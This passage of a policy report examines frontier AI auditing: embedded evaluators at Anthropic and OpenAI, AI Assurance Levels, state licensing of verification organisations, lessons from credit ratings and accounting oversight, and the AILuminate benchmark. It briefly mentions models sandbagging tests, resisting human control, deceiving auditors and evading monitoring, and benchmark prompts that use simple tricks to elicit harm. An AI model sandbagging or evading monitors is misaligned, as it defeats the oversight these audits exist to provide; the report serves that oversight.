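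This record is encouraging, but the relationship has not yet come under much pressure. In November METR disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR would find it much harder to tell Anthropic that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use, and Anthropic would then have a much stronger reason to end the arrangement.

The companies also choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. OpenAI approves the individual staff whom Transluce sends, though Transluce says this screening is for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Supporters reply that the companies have chosen well so far. Anthropic picked an organisation that had just criticised it, and Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of OpenAI's terms, approves of all four of its evaluators. Most of these evaluators also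 have less to lose by displeasing a company than Gujarat's auditors, who lived on fees from the plants they inspected.

Good choices by two companies are little evidence of how the other four will choose. Each of the four must find an auditor by 31 December, and the accord would let them pick a lenient one. The letter's signatories want conditions like theirs standardised and enforced, which would at least rule out the worst candidates. Using several evaluators could also help, if their work overlaps. At OpenAI, METR and Apollo will both examine whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, so each can partly check the other's work. But OpenAI chose both evaluators, whereas in Gujarat the researchers chose who did the backchecks.

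## AI Assurance Levels as a scale of confidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express differences in how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. For example, if METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI each reported finding no serious problem, METR's report would probably deserve more confidence, because METR can see far more.

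An AI Assurance Level measures how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions, whether those conclusions are favorable or not. An auditor who spends two years inside a company can show with high assurance that its safeguards are useless, while a three-week test that finds nothing wrong provides only low assurance despite the good result. Financial auditors similarly distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance.

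Brundage and colleagues mostly use favourable findings as examples, because they expect companies to get a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes. Readers might then never learn how serious the original problems were. METR avoided this in its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report by publishing its original criticism alongside an updated review that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

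### What an audit would cover

Under the proposal, auditors check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They look at four categories of risk. Intentional misuse is the use of AI to do harm, such as committing fraud or building a weapon. Unintended behaviour includes agents permanently deleting important files and models resisting human control. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of customers' data or model weights. "Emergent social phenomena" are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. According to the paper, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers these social harms, so an audit against those laws alone would miss them.

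The paper compares its list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covers all of them except those that involved narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. But a record of incidents is a poor test of whether the list covers gradual changes, and the paper deliberately leaves out some of these, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

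Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system. A developer runs many systems at once, and an internal research tool may have much wider permissions than the public chatbot.
- The configuration changes. The model stays the same, but the company connects a new tool, loosens a filter or sends some users to a different model.
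- Safe parts form an unsafe assembly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that uses many tools over a long task.
- Strong product security hides weak protection of the model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

Auditors therefore need to examine a company's computing hardware and its decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use, for example, may reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned.

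### The four levels

AAL-1, or limited assurance, is an audit of one system over a few weeks to a few months. The auditor sends requests to several versions of the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), with safety filters on and off, and reads the model's chain of thought. The company provides an organisation chart, a limited amount of other non-public information and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, briefly tries to get past the safeguards and interviews key staff.

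An AAL-1 audit can reveal capabilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't rule out capabilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models or deliberate concealment, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The authors considered this level achievable in January 2026, though they accept that it would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

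A June test shows the limits of quick testing. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 through an API on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had not seen any public model solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

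AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor gets a partial view of the models' inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, some training data and records of how the company allocates computing power. The company hands over documents such as its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The auditor can remove every safeguard, repeat some of the company's own tests and look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor also interviews staff in several departments to help find out whether they follow the written rules, and checks that the model it tested is the one in use.

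This is enough to expose sloppy work, broken rules and cherry-picked test results in the areas the auditor examined. It would probably miss problems elsewhere and deliberate deception by the company. The paper projected that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

At AAL-3, or high assurance, a lead auditor works with the company for several years and brings in many subcontractors. Auditors have full access to all models, can interview all relevant staff and can examine any system or decision. They review major training runs and releases as they happen, while automated monitoring looks for changes in the models' behaviour and unexplained use of computing power. Someone other than the company must fund the audit. AAL-3 should expose most concealment and any major undisclosed training run, but collusion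 or tampering with the monitoring could still defeat it. The paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

At AAL-4, or very high assurance, auditing is continuous, and auditors assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Several independently selected teams have full access and make unannounced inspections. They verify the computer chips, if necessary by destroying samples to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing. These methods should find even fairly small secret training runs, though not every new trick or unknown flaw in the cryptography. This level is called "treaty-grade" because it might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. The estimate for AAL-4 was late 2027, on the same condition about investment.

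For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### One company at two levels

Suppose a company called Tern develops a frontier model and sells an assistant for accountants that runs on it. Tern says the assistant cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, and that no model goes on sale until the head of safety approves it. Tern's engineers use a separate AI agent that can change the company's code.

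For an AAL-1 audit of version 3, Tern gives the auditors four weeks of API access, an interview with the head of safety and a signed statement that it followed its release rule. The hacking tests find nothing alarming, so the auditors can sign this statement: "In four weeks of testing through an API, we found no evidence that version 3 can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack." They can add that Tern told them it had followed its rule, but they can't confirm it. They also have no basis for a statement about the engineers' agent or the security of the weights.

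Now suppose Tern allows a five-month AAL-2 audit of the same release. The logs show that Tern ran its own hacking test 11 times with different settings and published only the most reassuring result. The decision records show that the head of safety approved version 3 two days after it went on sale. The auditors can now sign two more statements: "Tern selected the most favourable of 11 test results" and "Tern broke its release rule for version 3." They still can't sign "Tern has no undisclosed models", because they have seen only samples of its records.

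Tern looks worse at the higher level, although its product is exactly the same.

### When a finding lapses

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changes significantly, the finding should lose its status, or drop to a lower one, until an auditor has reviewed it. If Tern let its assistant write and run its own programs, the finding about cyberattacks would lapse, but the finding about the late approval would stand because it concerns a past event.

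Some things also need checking more often than others. One proposal is to examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with an extra review after a major event such as a training run, a release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings that can change overnight.

Deciding which changes should cancel a finding is difficult, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus. Auditors will never catch up if every small update cancels a finding, but if only a new model does, a company can remove a filter and keep its certificate. Even a clearly dated finding can be old by the time it is published. METR's November review, for example, covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July.

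### Where the 2026 arrangements fall

The scale was published before Anthropic and OpenAI let in embedded evaluators. The announced terms of those arrangements omit some of the facts needed to place them on the scale, so the levels in this table are estimates.

| Arrangement | Closest level | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3 | Whether METR can inspect model weights and complete computing records |
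| Apollo Research at OpenAI | AAL-2, on a narrow subject | How OpenAI selects the models and records, and whether Apollo can check for omissions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | AAL-1, with some deeper access | What OpenAI will refuse to show |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | How long the work will last, and what METR can see beyond one training run |
| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Unclear | Most details of their access |

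Goodfire is not in the table because part of its job is to help OpenAI improve its training, and the proposal would keep auditing separate from consulting.

METR has the strongest claim to AAL-2. It also meets AAL-3's condition on payment, since donations fund it. But Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, so METR can't count on the several years that AAL-3 requires. Brundage and colleagues mention embedded auditors as a simple way to provide the continuous monitoring that higher levels need. Embedding auditors doesn't by itself earn a level, though, because the levels apply to individual audits.

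METR's November assessment, for example, is harder to place on the AAL scale than METR's access is. METR published it three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, but an AAL-2 audit should take months. The assessment also covered only one subject, how AI affects the speed of Anthropic's research.

METR had much less access for other recent work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed its publication without redactions. The review seems to fall short of AAL-1, which includes testing the model. Yet Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits, even though they describe it as a review of Anthropic's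 methods and evidence. Two auditors could easily disagree about what the lowest level requires.

### Cost and the authors' interests

The proposal includes highly uncertain cost estimates: an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford this, but the proposal also covers firms that significantly extend someone else's frontier model, and some of these may be small. One risk acknowledged in the proposal is that a start-up might drop a product because it could not manage even a low-level audit. Exempting small firms would solve this problem but could leave a dangerous product unaudited.

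Qualified people may be harder to find than money. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. If governments required audits before this workforce had grown, auditors might rush out poor ones.

Some of the authors' employers could gain from more auditing. They include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, both of which employ some of the authors. Of the more than 40 authors,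 only Brundage is presented as endorsing every claim.

These interests are a reason to be careful with the paper's case for more auditing. But the authors put the best existing work, including METR's, at the lowest level, and they want limits on how much an auditor can earn from one client.

### Secrecy and the upper levels

The higher levels require companies to show auditors what they most want to protect, such as model weights and training data. Proposed safeguards include having auditors work on company premises, dividing sensitive material among them, and using software that keeps each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried such software, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

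Even if auditors can safely see all the evidence, the public may not be able to. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence. An AAL describes how much confidence the auditor's work can support, and a reader who distrusts the auditor may reasonably have less confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes about redactions, whereas Anthropic decides them itself.

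The upper levels may also be out of reach. The January paper called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods then available. An auditor at these levels has to establish that the company has left out nothing important, which is hard when an employee can carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors may eventually have to guard against deception by the AI models too. Reaching AAL-3 in early 2027 looks optimistic, given how much even METR's arrangement lacks. Still, levels that no audit has reached are useful because they discourage people from calling today's best audits "high assurance".

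### Mistaking a level for a safety grade

A company could advertise an "AAL-3 model", and a buyer used to star ratings would assume it was safer than an AAL-2 model. Salesforce's announcement about ISO 42001 shows how easily a statement about one thing becomes a claim about another. The paper sometimes adds to the confusion, for example by describing an AAL-1 audit as one that found "no glaring issues", which is a verdict on the company.

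An AI Assurance Level gives some information about safety, because a company with something to hide is less likely to give auditors access for several years, and auditors with that access may catch problems early. But the level is weak evidence compared with what the auditors found.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the scope, level, conclusions and reasoning together. A short label should at least pair the level with the main finding. Tern's label would then read "AAL-2: broke its own release rule", which would be much harder to use in an advertisement than the level alone.

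## Licensed verification organisations and who oversees them

An AI Assurance Level describes how much an audit can establish, but someone must also decide who is fit to carry it out. Under the White House accord, each company decides for itself. California and Connecticut have passed laws that give a state agency part of this job. The agency approves private testers, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and can remove bad ones. Neither law has taken effect yet.

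### How the model is meant to work

The idea of licensed verification organisations grew out of "regulatory markets", which Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI in detail, while companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. They therefore proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

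Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a summary of a February 2026 workshop, describes the version of licensed verification that has reached American legislatures. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the source of California's bill. The main change from Clark and Hadfield's plan is that participation is usually voluntary, so companies need a reason to take part.

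Suppose a state wants to stop homework chatbots from encouraging self-harm. It sets a limit of one such reply in every 100,000 conversations with distressed pupils, and licenses private independent verification organisations (IVOs) that can show they know how to measure that rate. A chatbot's maker picks an IVO, which runs simulated conversations using its own methods and repeats them when the product changes. If the chatbot stays within the limit, its maker can tell schools so, ask an insurer for better terms or, depending on the law, cite the result in court. State officials oversee the IVOs rather than testing the chatbot themselves, and withdraw the licence of any IVO that keeps passing dangerous products.

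An independent verification organisation (IVO) would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that a chatbot fails in at most one in 100,000 conversations. (If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.) Many of the conversations would have to be long. Panellists at the workshop noted that evaluators typically test a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of turns.

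Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, an outcome standard would limit how badly a product can behave. But it works best for harms that happen often enough to count. Nobody can measure how often frontier models escape human control, so a government would have to rely on indirect evidence of that risk, such as test scores.

### The laws as enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (signed text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A companion law on AI auditors passed at the same time (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Connecticut's pilot is section 47 of *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), a consumer-protection law that also covers e-cigarettes and mould removal. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 2 June (Smith, *Changes to Used Car Warranty Requirements Under Public Act 26-100*, 2026).

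| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves testers | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The same agency keeps a register of auditors | Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs |
| Basis for approval | Skill in assessing risks, expert staff, independence and control of conflicts of interest | A fee and information about the auditor | The applicant's targets, methods, staff and policies on conflicts of interest |
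| Grounds for removal | Include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and security lapses | Any breach of the law, after a chance to correct or contest it | Include misleading verification, lack of independence, and harm that exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods |
| Legal benefit to the company | The audit is relevant evidence, but not conclusive | None | Verification is admissible in some private lawsuits |
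| Timing | Agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 |

#### California

SB 813 leaves out the first step of Fathom's model, in which the state sets a safety outcome. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so common limits may still emerge.

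According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to write two tiers of standards, but the signed law includes neither the commission nor the tiers. The minimum standards would have tested whether a system met California law, and the advanced standards whether it substantially exceeded the minimum. This could have been the start of a rating, since buyers could have distinguished a product that barely passed from one that did much better.

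The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and no company has to hire an IVO. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The law doesn't require the report to include test results, so a school reading it might not learn which chatbots failed.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit to register first. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If a developer hires a team to test a new model's hacking ability, that test probably isn't a covered audit unless a state law requires it.

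An auditor can register without proving its competence, but must then follow rules of conduct. It may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. Its report must list anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. It must keep the evidence for ten years.

An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could submit a favourable report and then immediately ask the client for a job.

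The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, but it has no duty to inspect auditors routinely. New York City also relied on complaints, with poor results. But California protects employees who report an auditor, and those employees would know more about a bad audit than a New York job applicant knows about a hiring tool. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

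#### Connecticut and Virginia

Connecticut requires more of its applicants. For each risk, they must define an acceptable level, propose a way to measure it, set a target and explain how they will check that approved models continue to meet the target. Under the Act, applicants propose the outcomes and the department decides which applicants to approve, although Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the state sets the outcomes in the pilot.

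Five independent verification organisations (IVOs) could use five different definitions of acceptable risk. One might verify a chatbot that gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, while another might allow only one in a million. A pilot is a reasonable place to try different limits, but buyers would see the word "verified" on both products, and a company with a weak product would have reason to choose the more lenient IVO. The department can prevent this only by rejecting weak targets.

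Connecticut's commissioner can also revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm its programme was supposed to prevent and the harm exposes a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. Each IVO must also have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new intended use. The EU's rule on substantial modifications has a similar purpose.

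The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the law takes effect. By then the IVOs may have verified few models, and rare harms will have had little time to appear.

A Virginia bill would originally have had a state technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics. The enacted version, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), only orders a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do, and how much a scheme would cost. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, but the Virginia General Assembly still listed it as pending.

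### Federal and company proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have CAISI license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its own framework the following week, and OpenAI published a blueprint at about the same time. Fathom compares the three documents.

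| Proposal | What CAISI would set | Who chooses the tester | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Safety outcomes | CAISI decides which IVOs get a licence | A court, at the request of an attorney general |
| Anthropic's framework | Safety outcomes | Licensed evaluators, with safeguards against shopping for a lenient one | The government, after an outside assessment finds unacceptable risk |
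| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the audit method | The developer hires its own auditor | Nobody outside the company, since the government would only advise |

Licensing limits who may test a model, but if developers can choose among licensed testers, the testers still compete for their business. Anthropic's framework addresses this most directly by proposing pooled funding, which would make a tester's income depend less on any one developer, provided that developers do not control the pool's spending.

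Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, an IVO that found that a model was out of compliance or posed an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states. The attorneys general could then seek an injunction or penalties. A judge would hear the developer's side and give reasons, neither of which happened when the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market that same month. But courts can be slow, and an order against a model with downloadable weights would have to come before release.

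Anthropic would give the government more direct power to block a model, while OpenAI's approach leaves the final decision with the developer, which loses most from a delay. Fathom also criticises OpenAI for wanting CAISI to standardise the audit method without defining what is safe enough. Standardising the method first has some merit, because a safety limit means little until two laboratories can measure the same thing in the same way. But if no shared limit follows, each developer will set its own.

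Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. This seems sensible to the extent that buyers and insurers can punish a company for ordinary harms. Customers have much less reason to prefer a model that is harder for terrorists to misuse, since the victims would mostly be other people.

### When the rated company pays

Fathom expects competition among IVOs to produce "a race to the top on evaluations", but the history of credit ratings suggests that competition can also make evaluations weaker.

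A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these grades, but in the 1970s the large American agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's made the change a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), so for a while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging issuers in 1974, then rose to match. The increase was concentrated among bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

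More competition among credit rating agencies did not fix the problem. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

The damage was greatest in mortgage-backed securities, which banks assembled from thousands of home loans. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that got Moody's top grade that year. The grades were too high partly because of who paid for them, and partly because the agencies' models badly underestimated how far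 house prices could fall across the country at once. But an agency that corrected its model before its rivals would have lost business.

Regulators made credit ratings more valuable by writing them into law. Banks needed less capital to hold highly rated bonds, and some funds could buy only those bonds. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls such ratings "regulatory licences", because an issuer will pay for a rating that gives it access to buyers even if the rating contains little information. If a certificate from an independent verification organisation (IVO) protected a company in court, the company would likewise have a reason to pay for it even if it contained little information.

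SB 813 addresses part of this conflict. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment may not depend on the result. Rating agencies often earned most of their fee only if a bank chose them and the deal went ahead. California's rule should prevent that arrangement, but it doesn't address the risk that a strict IVO will not be hired again.

That next contract may matter even more in AI, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, whereas a bond-rating agency has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one. An IVO that specialises in these models could lose a fifth of its income by failing a single product. Brundage and colleagues' proposed cap on income from one client would help, but an IVO with four or five possible clients might be unable to meet it. A cap could work better for IVOs that test chatbots for schools and shops, because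 they would have many more clients.

### Assigning auditors through a clearinghouse

A company can't shop for a lenient tester if someone else picks one. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group in Washington, has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. An auditor would then gain nothing by pleasing the company, because the company could not hire it again. The successful reform in Gujarat also included assigning auditors, along with other changes.

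In 2010, the US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, a board would have chosen which agency produced the first rating of each mortgage-backed or similar security. The final law replaced this with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, never set up the system. Opponents worried that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve.

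Both worries apply to AI auditors. A clearinghouse could reduce the second by giving more work to auditors whose findings stood up to later checks. It would also have to match auditors to products, since an expert on biological weapons may know little about hiring software. For some frontier risks, only two or three teams may be qualified, and one of them may already work for the developer.

Assigning auditors also works badly in a voluntary scheme. A court had ordered audits of Gujarat's plants, so they could not withdraw when they were assigned a strict auditor. An AI company assigned one under SB 813 or Connecticut's pilot could leave. A clearinghouse needs either a law that makes audits compulsory or a benefit that companies don't want to lose. At the least, it could publish the names of companies that withdraw after learning who will audit them.

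### An inspector for the auditors

Another proposal would let companies choose their auditors but have a public body inspect the auditors' work. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Before then, accounting firms reviewed one another, much as accreditation bodies still do.

Any firm that audits companies on American stock markets must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the files from some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. It is funded mainly by a levy on public companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't cut the board's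 budget by complaining about an inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its rules.

In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. An audit can also be deficient even when the company's accounts are correct. Still, these deficiencies occur among auditors who have detailed standards, professional exams and more than 20 years of inspections. AI auditors have almost none of this, so they would probably do no better.

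The PCAOB's method would suit AI better than Gujarat's repeat measurements, because an inspector can identify a careless audit without an agreed way to measure harm. Suppose an IVO certifies that a chatbot rarely manipulates its users. Even an inspector who defines manipulation differently can check whether the IVO tested the version on sale, how many conversations it ran, whether anyone read the suspicious ones, and whether it left out results that the company disliked.

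California's AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, and the agency can demand information when it investigates a complaint. If the legislature added regular inspections of a random sample of audits, the agency could also find problems that nobody had reported. But it would need staff who understood the tests, and they are hard to hire on a government salary.

An inspector can also become too close to the firms it inspects. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff and used leaked lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and altered some of the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI inspections would be more exposed to such leaks because people often move between developers, evaluators and government institutes. A cooling-off period long enough to prevent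 the leaks would further shrink the pool of experts.

A public inspector can also lose its independence in other ways. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the provision. The companies under inspection may also help write the rules. California's working groups need engineers from AI companies because few other people know how the systems work, but those engineers' employers would benefit from easy standards. Including competitors helps a little, since one company may object to a rule written around another's product, but not when all of them want the same lenient rule.

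### Too few experts and too little demand

Qualified evaluators are scarce. If many companies sought verification at once, IVOs would have to hire people who were not ready or make companies wait, as Europe's notified bodies did with medical-device makers. An overworked IVO would also be tempted to test whatever was quickest to measure.

Weak demand may be the more pressing problem for now. Panellists at Fathom's workshop said that few companies were seeking independent assurance, and that venture capitalists hesitated to fund the market without evidence that it could grow. With so few jobs available, people have little reason to train for this work. A law that makes verification voluntary, such as California's, does little to change this, while a compulsory one would create demand faster than the supply of experts could grow.

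Lawmakers could phase in a requirement, starting with the few developers whose models pose catastrophic risks. Connecticut's limit of five IVOs is defensible for a similar reason, because a small department can supervise five more closely than fifty. But a company unhappy with a slow or expensive IVO has few alternatives, and the department may hesitate to revoke an approval when only four other IVOs remain.

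### What verification is worth in court

More companies might volunteer if a certificate protected them from lawsuits. Under an early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could have rebutted the presumption only with evidence of carelessness, most of which the company would have held.

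Supporters of such legal protection argue that it rewards companies for meeting a high standard and makes clearer what the law expects of them. Without some benefit, careful companies that pay for testing spend more than careless ones that skip it. The argument is strong if the certificate is reliable. If it isn't, a company can gain protection by passing a lenient test, and the victim bears the loss. Legal protection would also attract the companies that care least about the test results.

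California dropped the presumption. Under the signed law, an audit's having followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case. The clause applies if the audit took place, even if the result was bad, so a company that cites its audit may have to explain what the auditor found. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe any deficiencies they identify and, where appropriate, how to fix them, so an ignored recommendation could become strong evidence for the victim. That gives a company a reason to fix faults, but its lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to commission an audit.

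Connecticut's rule is narrower. A company can use its verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the case concerns a harm the state-approved verification covered. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) interprets the law as also withholding this benefit from a company that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

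Suppose an independent verification organisation (IVO) in Connecticut has verified that a homework chatbot rarely encourages self-harm. If a family sues because the chatbot encouraged their son to injure himself, the company that made it can show the verification to the court, and the family can argue that the tests were poor. If the chatbot instead gives him dangerous instructions for a chemistry experiment and he burns his hands, the verification is inadmissible, because the IVO did not test for that risk.

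## Two working scales for AI products, from MLCommons and UL Solutions

Two graded scales for AI products are already in use. MLCommons, an industry-backed non-profit that grew out of a project to measure how fast computers run AI, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent by how often they give harmful answers. UL Solutions rates AI products from Silver to Diamond, mainly by how much their makers disclose.

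### What AILuminate tests

MLCommons launched its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singaporean government agency. It is meant for general-purpose chatbots. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, sort the harmful answers it looks for into 12 categories:

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
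| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral) |

Each language has 24,000 prompts, split equally between a practice set and a hidden set for the official test. Both sets have 1,000 prompts per category and come from the same pool. MLCommons calls the practice prompts public, but it publishes only a tenth of them and gives developers the rest on request. In half the prompts, a malicious or vulnerable user asks outright for something harmful, and in the other half the user tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The chatbot answers once and the conversation ends.

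MLCommons tests the whole chatbot, including its filters and settings. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, any change that affects how the chatbot gets from prompt to answer makes it a different system, which needs its own test. This is stricter than the EU's rule on substantial modifications, and a company that adjusts its chatbot every week could hardly keep up with the retesting.

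### How the automated judges work

A panel of language models marks each chatbot's 12,000 answers, because there are too many for people to read. Some of these judges are built to detect harmful content, and others are general models with detailed instructions. MLCommons hired two companies to label sample answers for training the judges. Three people labelled each sample answer, and the majority label was used.

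The judges apply written rules to the answer rather than the prompt. A chatbot may describe a crime but may not encourage or enable one. It may write a scene in which one bank robber urges on another. The judges check specialised advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a heart drug can pass if it adds "check with your doctor", but one that gives the right dose without a disclaimer fails.

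Each judge assigns a probability to "safe" and to "unsafe". MLCommons measures the judge's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −(p log p + q log q)

Here p and q are the two probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, a judge that assigns 99% to one verdict has an entropy of 0.08, and one that assigns 60% has an entropy of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. Low-entropy verdicts are more likely to be correct. MLCommons sets a threshold on this measure to make each judge more or less cautious, then combines the verdicts into one. It keeps the judges' identities and the combining rule secret, because a developer that knew them could build the same judges into its chatbot as a filter and get a perfect score even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe.

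### From failure rate to grade

The score S is the percentage of answers that break the rules. MLCommons then divides it by the score of a reference system:

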